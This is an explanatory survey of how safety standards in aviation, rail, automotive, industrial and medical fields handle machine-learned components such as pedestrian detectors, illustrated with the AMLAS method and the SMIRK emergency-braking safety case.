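"Not recommended" is also weaker than "forbidden". Developers who use such a technique should explain why during safety planning and agree the reasons with the assessor.

Audrey Canning, who led the team maintaining the software part of the standard, reported in the IET's *Assurance in a Connected World* (2020) that the team had agreed in 2019 to clarify, at a minimum, whether the standard banned AI. She described some consensus among safety practitioners that complex AI should not be used directly in a safety function, but she thought it possible to set out the kind of justification developers would need for techniques rated "not recommended".

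The third edition of IEC 61508 may not settle much. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a consultancy's account of the draft, reports "some provision for non-deterministic algorithms" without detailed requirements. A frozen network is deterministic, so the provision may not cover the detector, depending on how the final text defines "non-deterministic".

The railway standard has a broader entry, which names "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". It makes no recommendation for or against using them in software of "basic integrity", which has no SIL. The draft amendment would leave the ratings unchanged but clarify that the table covers software that runs in the railway system. The table does not directly apply to tools that help people write that software, such as an AI system that drafts conventional code.

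Even on the narrow reading of IEC 61508, a pedestrian detector would have difficulty meeting the other recommendations. The 1997 draft highly recommends static analysis from SIL 2 upwards and structure-based testing at SILs 3 and 4. Even without the line about AI, neither technique would be informative about a million weights. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical applications.

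### What transfers to a learned component

The table applies the distinction between code and learned function to the main requirements of all three standards. "Transfers if adapted" means the purpose of the requirement still makes sense, but developers need a different way to meet it.

| | Requirement | For a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Transfers** | Hazard analysis and integrity levels | Unchanged, because the harm from a missed pedestrian is the same |
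| | Coding rules, code reviews and structural coverage | For the code that runs the network |
| | Limits on running time and memory | Often easier to check than for a program with many branches |
| | Version control and analysis of changes | Must include the weights and the data |
| **Transfers if adapted** | A complete specification | A partial specification and requirements for the data |
| | Tests derived from requirements | Tests derived from invariants and from categories of images |
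| | Limits on complexity | Limits on units, layers or connections instead of lines of code |
| | Diverse versions of a program | Different types of network, trained on different data |
| **Does not transfer** | Tracing each requirement to the part that implements it | No identifiable group of weights implements "detect wheelchairs" |
| | Inspections and walk-throughs of the implementation | Reviewers cannot read the function from the weights |
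| | Structural coverage as a check on the tests | One image can run all the code, and neuron coverage is a poor replacement |

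## What do the standards written for machine learning require?

Standards committees have begun to write requirements for the parts of a learned component that older standards cannot cover. Most of the new documents replace the complete specification with a description of the conditions in which the component has to work, requirements for its data, and measurable performance targets. Developers check the data, the training and the trained network's results instead of reviewing code. The documents differ more on how dangerous a network's task may be.

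| Document | Field | Status in early December 2026 | Highest integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Aircraft and air traffic control | Draft | DAL C in the 2025 draft |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | European aviation | Proposed rules | Restricted at first; EASA's guidance excludes DAL A and B |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Road vehicles: hazards without a malfunction | Published | No limit |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Road vehicles: AI components | Published | No limit |
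| UL 4600 (2020) | Self-driving vehicles | Published | No limit |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Any industry | Published as advice | Depends on the technology and its use |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 (2026) | Medical devices | Published as guidance | Does not use integrity levels |

### The "machine learning constituent"

EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation equipment in Europe, and SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019. The committee is writing the standard ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), regulators will probably accept compliance with ED-324 as compliance with the coming European rules, much as they accept DO-178C for conventional software.

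Progress on the standard has been slow. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides, presented the seventh draft to the FAA. The drafters were then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. The target is now 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the standard as a draft.

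The draft's basic unit is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models plus the data processing they need. Engineers treat it as "a single entity for assurance purposes". Suppose a camera system warns pilots about vehicles on the runway. The constituent includes the code that crops each image, the network, and the code that turns the network's score into a warning. Assessing the network alone would be misleading, because an update to the cropping code would give the network inputs unlike those it was trained on, even though its weights stayed the same. The cockpit display is outside the constituent, so conventional standards cover it.

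The usual aircraft safety assessment still determines what the machine-learning constituent must do and at which assurance level. DO-178C still covers the software that runs it, and DO-254 covers the hardware. ED-324 adds a layer between the safety assessment and those two standards.

### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA's guidance and the ED-324 draft both extend the V-shaped process into a W, with one V for learning and another for implementation. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's definition of the aim, "learning assurance". Developers must show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", that the constituent meets its requirements, and that it copes with new and disturbed inputs. For the runway warning, with invented numbers, the work would go roughly as follows:

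1. Engineers describe the operational design domain: daylight, visibility above 2 km, and no snow. Within it, the constituent must miss fewer than 1 in 500 vehicles.
2. They write requirements for the images, such as at least 400 of every type of vehicle in every kind of weather. They collect and label the images, then divide them into sets for training, for choosing between candidate networks, and for the final test.
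3. They train the network and record the data, settings and software, so that an investigator can later find out how this version came about.
4. They test the chosen network on the images they kept aside. They also add noise or raindrops to the images, and estimate how much worse the network might do on images it has never processed.
5. Programmers implement the frozen network on the aircraft's computer under DO-178C.
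6. Engineers check that the implemented network performs as well as the trained one, and then test the whole warning system.

Steps 5 and 6 resemble conventional development because the programmers use the trained network as a complete specification. The difficult judgements are in the first four steps, where nobody can calculate the right answer.

There, the operational design domain has to fill much of the role of a specification. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about EASA's latest guidance, reports that EASA calls it a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least establish that the network produced it in conditions the network was designed for. This is a weak substitute, because a network can still fail in those conditions, for example by missing a van in perfect daylight.

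A more detailed description helps. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents a method for writing one and applies it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. The resulting description was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task. But collision avoidance is a favourable case, because its inputs are a handful of numbers, such as distance and closing speed, and engineers can state the permitted range of each. A list of weather conditions such as "daylight, no snow" would not lead engineers to consider a yellow truck in front of a yellow field, however long the list was.

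The estimate in step 4 is also hard to produce. In its guidance, EASA asks for "quantifiable generalization bounds", meaning a numerical limit on how much worse the network could do on new data. Classical bounds that depend on the number of weights are usually useless for a large network, because they don't rule out an error rate of 100%. EASA has sponsored a research project, MLEAP, to find practical methods.

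EASA asks for explanations of how the constituent produces its results, partly to replace code review. Engineers and accident investigators need technical detail, while pilots need explanations they can use while flying. EASA accepts that it may be impossible to explain the network's logic fully, and expects extra safety measures in that case.

### Can a network that makes mistakes be "correct"?

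SAE International and EUROCAE hold that a deployed model is software, and that it is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". Developers may attach reports of open problems to a qualified model, as they do with conventional software.

This sounds odd because every detector makes mistakes, and the same slides equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of error. The two statements are consistent if "correct" means that the model meets a requirement that already allows some errors. If the requirement allows a pedestrian detector to miss 1 person in 1,000, a detector that misses 1 in 2,000 is correct, and none of its misses is a software fault.

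Treating a frozen network as software has practical advantages. The network is a fixed file, so engineers can test it, approve it and compare it with the one on board. Developers also cannot excuse themselves by claiming that it is inherently unpredictable.

A detector can meet a requirement on its average miss rate and still miss everyone in a small group. If 1 pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair, a detector that finds everyone except wheelchair users misses 1 person in 2,000, so it meets the requirement and counts as correct. To prevent this, the requirement needs a separate limit for each group that the detector might miss, which means someone has to think of wheelchair users before the test.

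### How far aviation regulators will go

The 2025 draft of ED-324 covers only supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers for the training examples, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. Developers cannot use the standard if the safety assessment assigns a level above DAL C. The drafters describe this limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. They plan to cover reinforcement learning in a later issue, and EUROCAE expects a report in mid-2027 on what that would require.

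EASA's guidance has the same upper limit. It also does not allow a network's assurance level to be lowered just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

The binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules on AI, to apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety. They cover systems that assist people (EASA's Level 1) and systems that act under human oversight (Level 2). In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular fields, such as airports. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that it will limit the criticality of AI systems at first and will not permit them to learn during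 operation.

The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* draws on EASA's framework because the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning. A special condition lets a regulator set requirements for a novel design without waiting for general rules.

In June 2026 EASA proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit facts and rules) and Level 3 systems, which may operate with nobody present (EASA, 2026). The interest in symbolic AI comes partly from industry. EASA noted in the previous issue that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards such methods.

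The proposal most relevant to integrity levels is a credit for "net safety benefit". As mefby describes it, developers who show that an AI system makes operations safer overall could assure it one level lower than usual. An EASA board would decide each case, and the credit would not be available where a failure could be catastrophic.

The idea corrects a bias in conventional certification, which considers the harm a system's failure could do but gives no credit for accidents the system prevents. However, the benefit is an estimate, and developers working at a lower level gather less evidence about the network the estimate depends on. If they overestimated the benefit, the network would get too little scrutiny. The credit would be easier to defend if developers had to establish the benefit with evidence that meets the original, stricter level.

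### Three standards for one car

Carmakers have to combine three standards. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, which the standard calls a functional insufficiency. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as tailoring and extending both for AI components. For a pedestrian detector, the work divides roughly like this:

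| What goes wrong | Main standard |
|---|---|
| A fault in the memory chip changes some of the weights | ISO 26262 |
| A programmer swaps the red and blue channels of the image | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun dazzles a camera that is working normally | ISO 21448 |
| The training images include too few wheelchair users | ISO/PAS 8800 |

The standards overlap. A detector that misses a wheelchair user also has a functional insufficiency, so ISO 21448 applies to the hazard, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers how developers should deal with the hazard's cause.

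ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Low sun is a known hazard, so engineers can add a sun visor, test it and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A pedestrian in a carnival costume may be an unknown hazard. Developers look for such cases by driving in varied conditions and searching for combinations nobody had considered. Each discovery turns an unknown hazard into a known one, but developers have no way to count those that remain.

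Some functions need only two of the standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to an AI component that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, and ISO 26262 still covers the conventional parts. The paper leaves out ISO 21448 because the function has no complex sensors such as cameras. That is reasonable as long as somebody still looks for insufficiencies. If the training data came from new batteries, the component might overestimate the charge in an old one on a freezing day, and the car could lose power on a motorway although nothing had malfunctioned.

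### Where the requirements for the AI component come from

According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving the component's safety requirements from sources including its function, the safety requirements assigned to it, the definition of its possible inputs, the properties it should have (such as robustness), safety analyses, and insufficiencies found during operation. If cars in service repeatedly failed to detect people carrying large boxes, for example, the carmaker would add a requirement to detect them, collect more images of them and retrain the detector. Conventional specifications also change after accidents, but developers of a machine-learned component expect its specification to be incomplete from the start.

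ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into performance targets for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that no one has done this for cars that drive themselves in some conditions and ask the driver to take over in others.

An invented example shows why the conversion is difficult. Suppose the car may seriously injure a pedestrian at most once in 10 million hours, and someone steps into its path once in 100 hours. That makes 100,000 encounters for each permitted injury, so if every miss led to a serious injury, the detector could miss at most 1 person in 100,000.

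Engineers usually measure a detector on single images, though, and the car takes several images of each person before it has to brake. Suppose it takes five, and braking requires the detector to find the person in only one. If its mistakes were independent, it could miss the person in 1 image out of 10, because

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000.

But if the cause of a miss in one image also caused misses in the other four, the same detector would miss 1 person in 10, which is 10,000 times too many. The right target for single images therefore depends on how strongly the mistakes are linked, which the carmaker cannot know until it has built and tested the detector.

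### UL 4600 asks for an argument

UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, requires developers to write a safety case for the whole vehicle and lets them choose their methods. The standard lists subjects the argument must address and mistakes it should avoid, but prescribes no particular tests, number of test miles or failure rate. One company might base its argument on millions of simulated encounters with pedestrians, and another on a lidar that stops the car for any obstacle. An independent assessor judges whether the argument and evidence are good enough.

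Of the documents in the table, UL 4600 relies least on a prescribed process. Its lists still provide some of the benefit of a process standard, because a company cannot leave out a subject just because it hasn't thought of it. Its weakness is that much depends on the assessor. If two assessors disagree about whether a simulator is realistic enough, the standard has no numerical threshold to settle the disagreement.

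Bezzecchi and colleagues list UL 4600 among the influences on the aviation committee's ED-324, along with AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety arguments about learned components.

### Classes of technology and use

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that reviewed the techniques in IEC 61508, offers a way to sort AI applications in any industry. It puts the technology into one of three classes:

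- **Class I:** developers can use the existing safety standards. A short decision tree that reviewers can read might qualify.
- **Class II:** the existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.
- **Class III:** nobody knows a set of methods that would be sufficient.

It then classifies how the AI is used. At levels A1 and A2, the AI is part of the safety system, but it can make decisions automatically only at A1. Levels B1 and B2 make a similar distinction for AI that engineers use only during development. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, as when its maintenance advice makes a turbine trip more often. At level D, the AI cannot affect the safety function because the designers have isolated it.

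A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes is at level A1. If it belongs in Class II, its developers can proceed with additional methods, but if it belongs in Class III, they have no accepted way to use it. A carmaker would cite its tests and monitors as the additional methods, and a critic would deny that they are sufficient. Choosing a class depends on settling that disagreement, so the classification cannot resolve it. The classification is more useful for ruling out excuses, since a company cannot exempt its maintenance adviser from scrutiny just because the adviser does not interact directly with the protection system.

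TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains advice, not requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to turn that advice into requirements, and it was still in draft in 2025. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists TR 5469 with separate documents on the trustworthiness, controllability and quality of AI systems. A developer may need several of these for one safety case.

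ISO/TS 24971-2 explains how to apply ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, to machine learning. Under ISO 14971, manufacturers identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep collecting information after the device goes on sale. For a network that recognises skin cancer, one hazard would be that it misses tumours on dark skin because most of its training images showed pale skin.

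The guidance excludes large language models. A manufacturer that builds one into a medical device must still manage the risks under ISO 14971, but without this guidance. The exclusion is understandable, because a large language model can receive almost any text as input, so its intended conditions of use are much harder to describe than those of a network that examines photographs of skin.

### When must developers qualify an AI tool?

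Qualifying a tool means showing that it is reliable enough for developers to depend on its output. DO-178C requires this when a tool replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output. Under ISO 26262, developers consider whether a tool error could introduce or hide a fault, and how likely they are to catch the error. EASA applies the same logic to AI tools.

The answer therefore depends on the tool's job more than on whether it contains AI. A carmaker developing a pedestrian detector might use these:

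| Tool | Effect of an error | Does the carmaker need to qualify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Program that trains the network | Poor weights | Usually not, because independent tests check the finished network |
| AI that labels the training images | The network learns from wrong labels | Usually not, for the same reason |
| AI that labels the test images | The tests count some misses as correct answers | Yes, unless people check all the labels |
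| Program that converts the network for the car's computer | The car runs a slightly different network | Not if engineers test the converted version thoroughly |
| AI that writes conventional code | Faulty code | Not if others fully verify the code |

EASA's guidance requires developers to identify the training software, but they need to qualify it only if they want to use its reliability as evidence. EASA prefers that developers depend on the training software as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen network.

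Labelling the test images is the most dangerous job to automate. Suppose the test set contains 20,000 pedestrians, and the AI labeller overlooks 40 of them, all in wheelchairs. If the detector has learned from similar data, it may overlook the same 40, and its output will match the labels perfectly. Checking a random 1% of the pedestrians would probably not reveal the problem, because the sample would have about a two-in-three chance of including none of the 40.

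Qualifying the labeller would also be hard. Its developers would have to show that it recognises pedestrians reliably, and like the detector's developers, they have no complete specification for that. It is usually simpler to have people label the test images and use AI to label the training images, where later tests can expose its mistakes.

### Are the new standards too permissive?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks regulators may concede too much. It told Halldale that AI systems must meet the same standards as any other aviation system. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions, and it opposes giving AI even limited authority over operations.

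Taken literally, the demand for understanding would exclude large neural networks from this work. Limiting networks to DAL C or lower partly resolves the objection, because it keeps them out of functions whose failure could cause a crash. The objection still applies to Level 2 systems, which can act on their own while a person supervises, and to the proposed credit for net safety benefit.

The criticism that the standards are too permissive is stronger for cars than for aircraft. Aviation committees would not accept a network whose failure could directly kill people, but ISO/PAS 8800 sets no such limit, and a pedestrian detector's failure can directly kill someone. Carmakers can reply that they may add a conventionally programmed brake that uses lidar, so that the detector is not the only protection. That reply depends on the design of the particular car, so carmakers have to show in the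 safety case that people are adequately protected if the detector fails. Aviation's limit makes that argument unnecessary.

### Are they too bound to process?

The FAA has the opposite concern about ED-324. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it objects that the draft emphasises how developers build a network over how the deployed network behaves. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and provide evidence for each:

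- **precision:** how closely the outputs match the right answers in the data
- **behaviour:** what the network does inside and outside its operational design domain
- **expected error:** a statistical measure of its mistakes in use
- **confidence:** a statistical assessment of how good its outputs are
- **sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes a little
- **data completeness:** whether the data cover all valid inputs

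Most of these requirements concern the product, so a developer with tidy records but a poor network would find it harder to win approval. But the FAA defines "unintended behaviour" as the output for inputs outside the operational design domain. A detector that recognises people partly by the stripes of a crossing would do so on ordinary streets, which are inside its domain, so its output would count as intended. Developers would have to catch the problem through the error figures.

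In ED-324's defense, it also sets performance requirements, and test results mean little without controls on the data. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis. EASA is writing general rules first, while the FAA approves individual projects and learns from them. Bezzecchi and two colleagues warn that satisfying both agencies could cost so much that manufacturers abandon the technology. All three work for aircraft or equipment manufacturers, which would benefit from a single process.

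Neither side has much of a service record to cite. Networks at DAL C and D could build one where failures would do less harm, but it would provide little evidence about the higher levels. For large aircraft, designers aim to limit a major failure, the kind associated with DAL C, to at most about once in 100,000 flying hours, and the target for DAL A is 10,000 times stricter.

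## What does a complete safety case for a neural network contain?

UL 4600 leaves developers to work out the safety argument themselves. York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed outline for the learned component. It divides the work into six stages, each of which produces one part of the argument.

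Each stage has an argument pattern, a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation with blanks to fill in. The top claim is that "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". Developers replace the words in brackets and attach their evidence. Patterns save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

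### The six stages of AMLAS

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it | The other five stages | Product |
| 2. Safety requirements | The network's measurable requirements capture what safety demands of the component | Expert review, or simulation of a system that meets them | Product |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough for training and testing | Checks of the data, and a log of how the team produced them | Process |
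| 4. Model learning | The team chose and trained the network suitably | Development log | Process |
| | The network meets its requirements on the team's own test data | Internal test results | Product |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its requirements on data its developers have not used | Independent test results and, where feasible, mathematical proof | Product |
| | The testers were independent of the developers | Verification records | Process |
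| 6. Deployment | The network still meets its requirements in the finished system | Tests on the real hardware | Product |
| | The owner will detect and deal with broken assumptions during operation | Monitoring arrangements | Process |

The main argument is based on the product claims. The claims about data and training give reasons for confidence in that argument, much as Habli and colleagues attached process-based arguments to the evidence about their missile.

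Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs:

1. **Scoping.** The engineers start from the hazard that the car drives past a stop sign. They require the component to detect any stop sign on the car's route in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it. It may report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of images. A conventional program could have the same requirements.
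2. **Safety requirements.** The engineers translate these into a score that developers of detectors use, and set a minimum of 0.90. This is a performance requirement. A robustness requirement adds that the network must reach the same score in rain, fog and glare, and when the sign is damaged or partly hidden.
3. **Data.** The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The images in the example come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones.
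4. **Model learning.** The developers train many networks and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms. They record their reasons.
5. **Verification.** Independent testers look for realistic images that might defeat the network, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. They keep these from the developers, who might otherwise train the network to pass those particular tests without curing the underlying weakness.
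6. **Deployment.** Engineers repeat the tests on the car's own computer. They also review the hazards after the system enters service. When doctors began using an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, they found a hazard that the designers had missed: the system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. AMLAS covers only the component, and mainly networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. Like DO-178C, it assumes that the hazard analysis of the whole system is correct.

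### SMIRK, an emergency brake with a public safety case

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that brakes for pedestrians in a commercial driving simulator. A Swedish group of companies and researchers built it over two years and published its code, data and complete safety case. They followed AMLAS without help from its inventors at York, apart from a workshop. They warn against using SMIRK in a real car.

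SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car is on course to hit within four seconds. When it detects one, a network with about 7.5 million weights checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few programmed rules check whether the result is physically plausible. If both checks pass, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

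The operational design domain is deliberately tiny:

- a single-lane country road with clear markings, between open green fields
- clear daylight with the sun overhead
- a car travelling at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic
- at most one pedestrian, standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h

The hazard analysis for SMIRK identified two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the developers call ghost braking. They rated ghost braking as potentially fatal and almost impossible for the driver to counteract.

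They then set numerical performance requirements. The table compares these requirements with the results of the developers' internal tests and the independent tests. In the first two rows, the independent results are for children, the group on which the detector performed worst.

| Requirement | Limit | Internal tests | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 95.9% | 99.4% (children) |
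| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.31% | 0.81% (children) |
| False detections per image within 80 m, detector alone | At most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.21% |
| The same, with the check for unfamiliar images | At most 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss | At most 1% | 0.24% | 2.3% |
| Largest error in a pedestrian's position | 50 cm | 12.7 cm | 12.8 cm |

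SMIRK also had to process ten images a second, and the slowest image took about a twentieth of a second. The robustness requirements have no numerical limits of their own. The detector must perform as required throughout the domain and find pedestrians whatever their size, appearance or upright pose. "Upright" excludes anyone sitting or lying in the road.

The detector alone produced too many false detections in both sets of tests, so SMIRK meets that requirement only with the help of the second network. The result for sequences is more troubling because the developers declared the requirement satisfied, although the independent tests found more than one miss in 2.3% of sequences and the written limit is 1%. They had judged the internal result against a limit of 3%, so either the written requirement or the verdict contains a mistake. Readers can notice this problem only because the evidence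 is public, and an assessor of a real car would have to settle which one is wrong.

### SMIRK's data and its check for unfamiliar images

The data requirements follow the four qualities in AMLAS. The images must show the road from the car's viewpoint (relevance) and include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres (completeness). The label around each pedestrian must enclose the whole person and be at most 10% too large in any dimension (accuracy). The data must include enough examples of each sex and age group for detection to be fair across groups (balance).

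Scripts generated all the images. The simulator has eight pedestrian figures, and each appeared in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. Five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, stood in for other objects. The developers trained the detector on three adult figures and a cylinder. The independent testers used a businesswoman, a boy, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid, so the detector had to recognise figures it had not been trained on.

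The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses the part of the image around the detected object to about a thirtieth of its size and then reconstructs it. Because it learned from the training images, it reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction error is too large, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake.

The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole image, but the background obscured the differences between objects. Using only the area around the object worked better, except at close range, where the autoencoder could not reliably distinguish the cylinder from a person, so they switched off the check for objects less than 10 metres away.

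This check reduces ghost braking, but it could make the other hazard worse. If the detector correctly found a person in a wheelchair but the autoencoder classified the image as unfamiliar, SMIRK would not brake. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it for the rest of the encounter, so it would not brake later either. The developers can accept this because a driver is still in control and can brake, which would not be the case in a driverless car.

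Tests of the complete system covered 25 pedestrian scenarios. The developers chose them from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two, both of which had the person starting no more than 20 metres ahead. In 13 separate scenarios with simple shapes, it never braked.

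The safety case contains the 34 documents and data sets that AMLAS prescribes, which is a lot for a scenario with one pedestrian on an empty road. The developers found that companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the group removed most of the information about which partner had done what. The group admits that this weakens the work. It particularly weakens the process claims, because outsiders cannot fully check who was independent of whom.

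### A wildfire detector and a driverless train

In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) applied AMLAS to a network that looks for fires from orbit. Each of eight small satellites would photograph the ground and send a short text message when its network detected a fire. A satellite needs about eight minutes to send 30 full images, and could send many thousands of these messages in that time. This is a good reason to analyse the images on board, but a conventional program on board would save just as much time.

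The hazards resemble SMIRK's. The emergency services may miss a fire or go to one that does not exist. The system must identify 95% of the active fires its instruments capture and locate each to within 200 metres. It must also raise no more false alarms than the existing warning service, which averages 52 a month. Hawkins and colleagues point out that these requirements would apply equally to a conventional component. They did not assign the network a further requirement, to warn the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting, because meeting it depends mostly on how often a satellite passes over.

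The case is easier to defend than SMIRK's for three reasons. The limit on false alarms comes from a service that people already use. The training images are real and come from two satellites with similar instruments. A response authority considers each alert before sending anyone, whereas SMIRK acts within seconds. Engineers can also compare the network's alerts with other records of fires during operation and update the software if it performs badly.

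Driverless trains are a harder case because they must detect obstacles on an open track with nobody in the cab, and a false alarm can cause emergency braking. Thomas and Conrad (2025) report in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that the German project safe.trAIn considers a 1% chance of failing when needed an appropriate target. They expect good work on a network alone to achieve only a low level of integrity, which is not enough for most safety-critical uses. The remaining integrity has to come from the design of the whole system, for example by pairing the network with a conventional component that checks it, or by comparing its output with a map. The safety case for the network then becomes one part of an argument about how the parts compensate for each other's mistakes.

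*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), from the same project, builds its argument from a list of known weaknesses of AI instead of following the stages of development. Engineers turn each weakness into requirements they can verify. The paper applies this method to a network that marks which pixels of an image belong to the track. Starting from a list makes it harder to overlook a familiar weakness, but it helps less with one that nobody has listed.

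### Do the data requirements cover the domain?

SMIRK's data must include every type of pedestrian in its operational design domain. The developers identified those types from the simulator's catalogue of figures, so the data are complete almost by definition, even though all the children in the catalogue are boys and nobody uses a wheelchair. Developers could not establish completeness this way for a real street, because it has no such catalogue.

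A large number of images can also give a false impression of variety. The independent tests used 208,884 images, but these showed only three pedestrian figures and two shapes. The tests provide good evidence about how distance and angle affect the detection of those figures, but far less about how well the detector would detect a fourth figure.

The number of possible combinations of conditions soon becomes too large for a real data set to cover. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues describe a system that must recognise 43 types of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of concealment, there are 16,856 combinations. They accept that complete data are impossible for most practical systems and ask developers to explain why the gaps do not matter. A team with no images of a 40 mph sign in light rain might argue that it has plenty of 30 mph and 50 mph signs in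 the same rain. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that the network treats the signs similarly.

Thomas and Conrad recommend dividing the domain into many narrow "micro" domains, each with its own requirement, training data and tests. One micro domain might cover a person standing beside a straight track at dusk. Dividing the domain this way would reveal conditions that the team had listed but barely tested, though not conditions missing from the list. Paterson and colleagues say it is an open question how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective.

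Nobody can prove that a neural network's data is complete, or that conventional software's requirements are. But gaps in the data are harder to assess than gaps in requirements, even if they are equally common. If the requirements for a lidar-based braking system omit wheelchair users, reviewers can still work out from its code that it will stop for them, whereas a network's response to a case missing from its data is unknown until somebody tests it.

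### Does the threshold follow from the hazard analysis?

Some of the numbers in SMIRK's requirements follow from the hazard. At 70 km/h, a car travels 78 metres in four seconds, so it makes sense to require detection within 80 metres. The developers also checked the four-second limit against braking distances at different speeds.

The 93% has a weaker basis. It comes from the AMLAS guidance, which gives "at least 0.93" as an example of a performance requirement. SMIRK's developers adopted the figure and then confirmed in simulation that the system worked. Their tests show that SMIRK could meet the threshold and brake successfully, but not that a detector that only just met it would be safe enough. Showing that would require deriving a limit for the component from the tolerable number of injuries, an approach that *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components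 in System Assurance* (2021) emphasizes.

The limit on false detections applies to an average, which can hide a hazard. In the internal tests, the detector alone made 444 false detections, of which roughly 430 were cones or spheres. The test set had 4,387 images of these shapes, so the detector mistook about one in ten of them for a pedestrian. The reported rate was 0.42% per image because 97% of the images showed a pedestrian, and ghost braking cannot occur in those. Adding more pedestrian images would have lowered the rate further without making ghost braking less likely.

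The same measure can also be too strict. The developers counted a detection as false if the area shared by the detector's box and the correct box was less than half the total area the two boxes cover. A box around only the upper 40% of a pedestrian would therefore count as a false detection, even though braking would be right. Many of the false detections in the independent tests were of distant children whom the detector had found but outlined poorly. The developers report that newcomers to the project struggled with this, and recommend teaching everyone involved what the measures mean.

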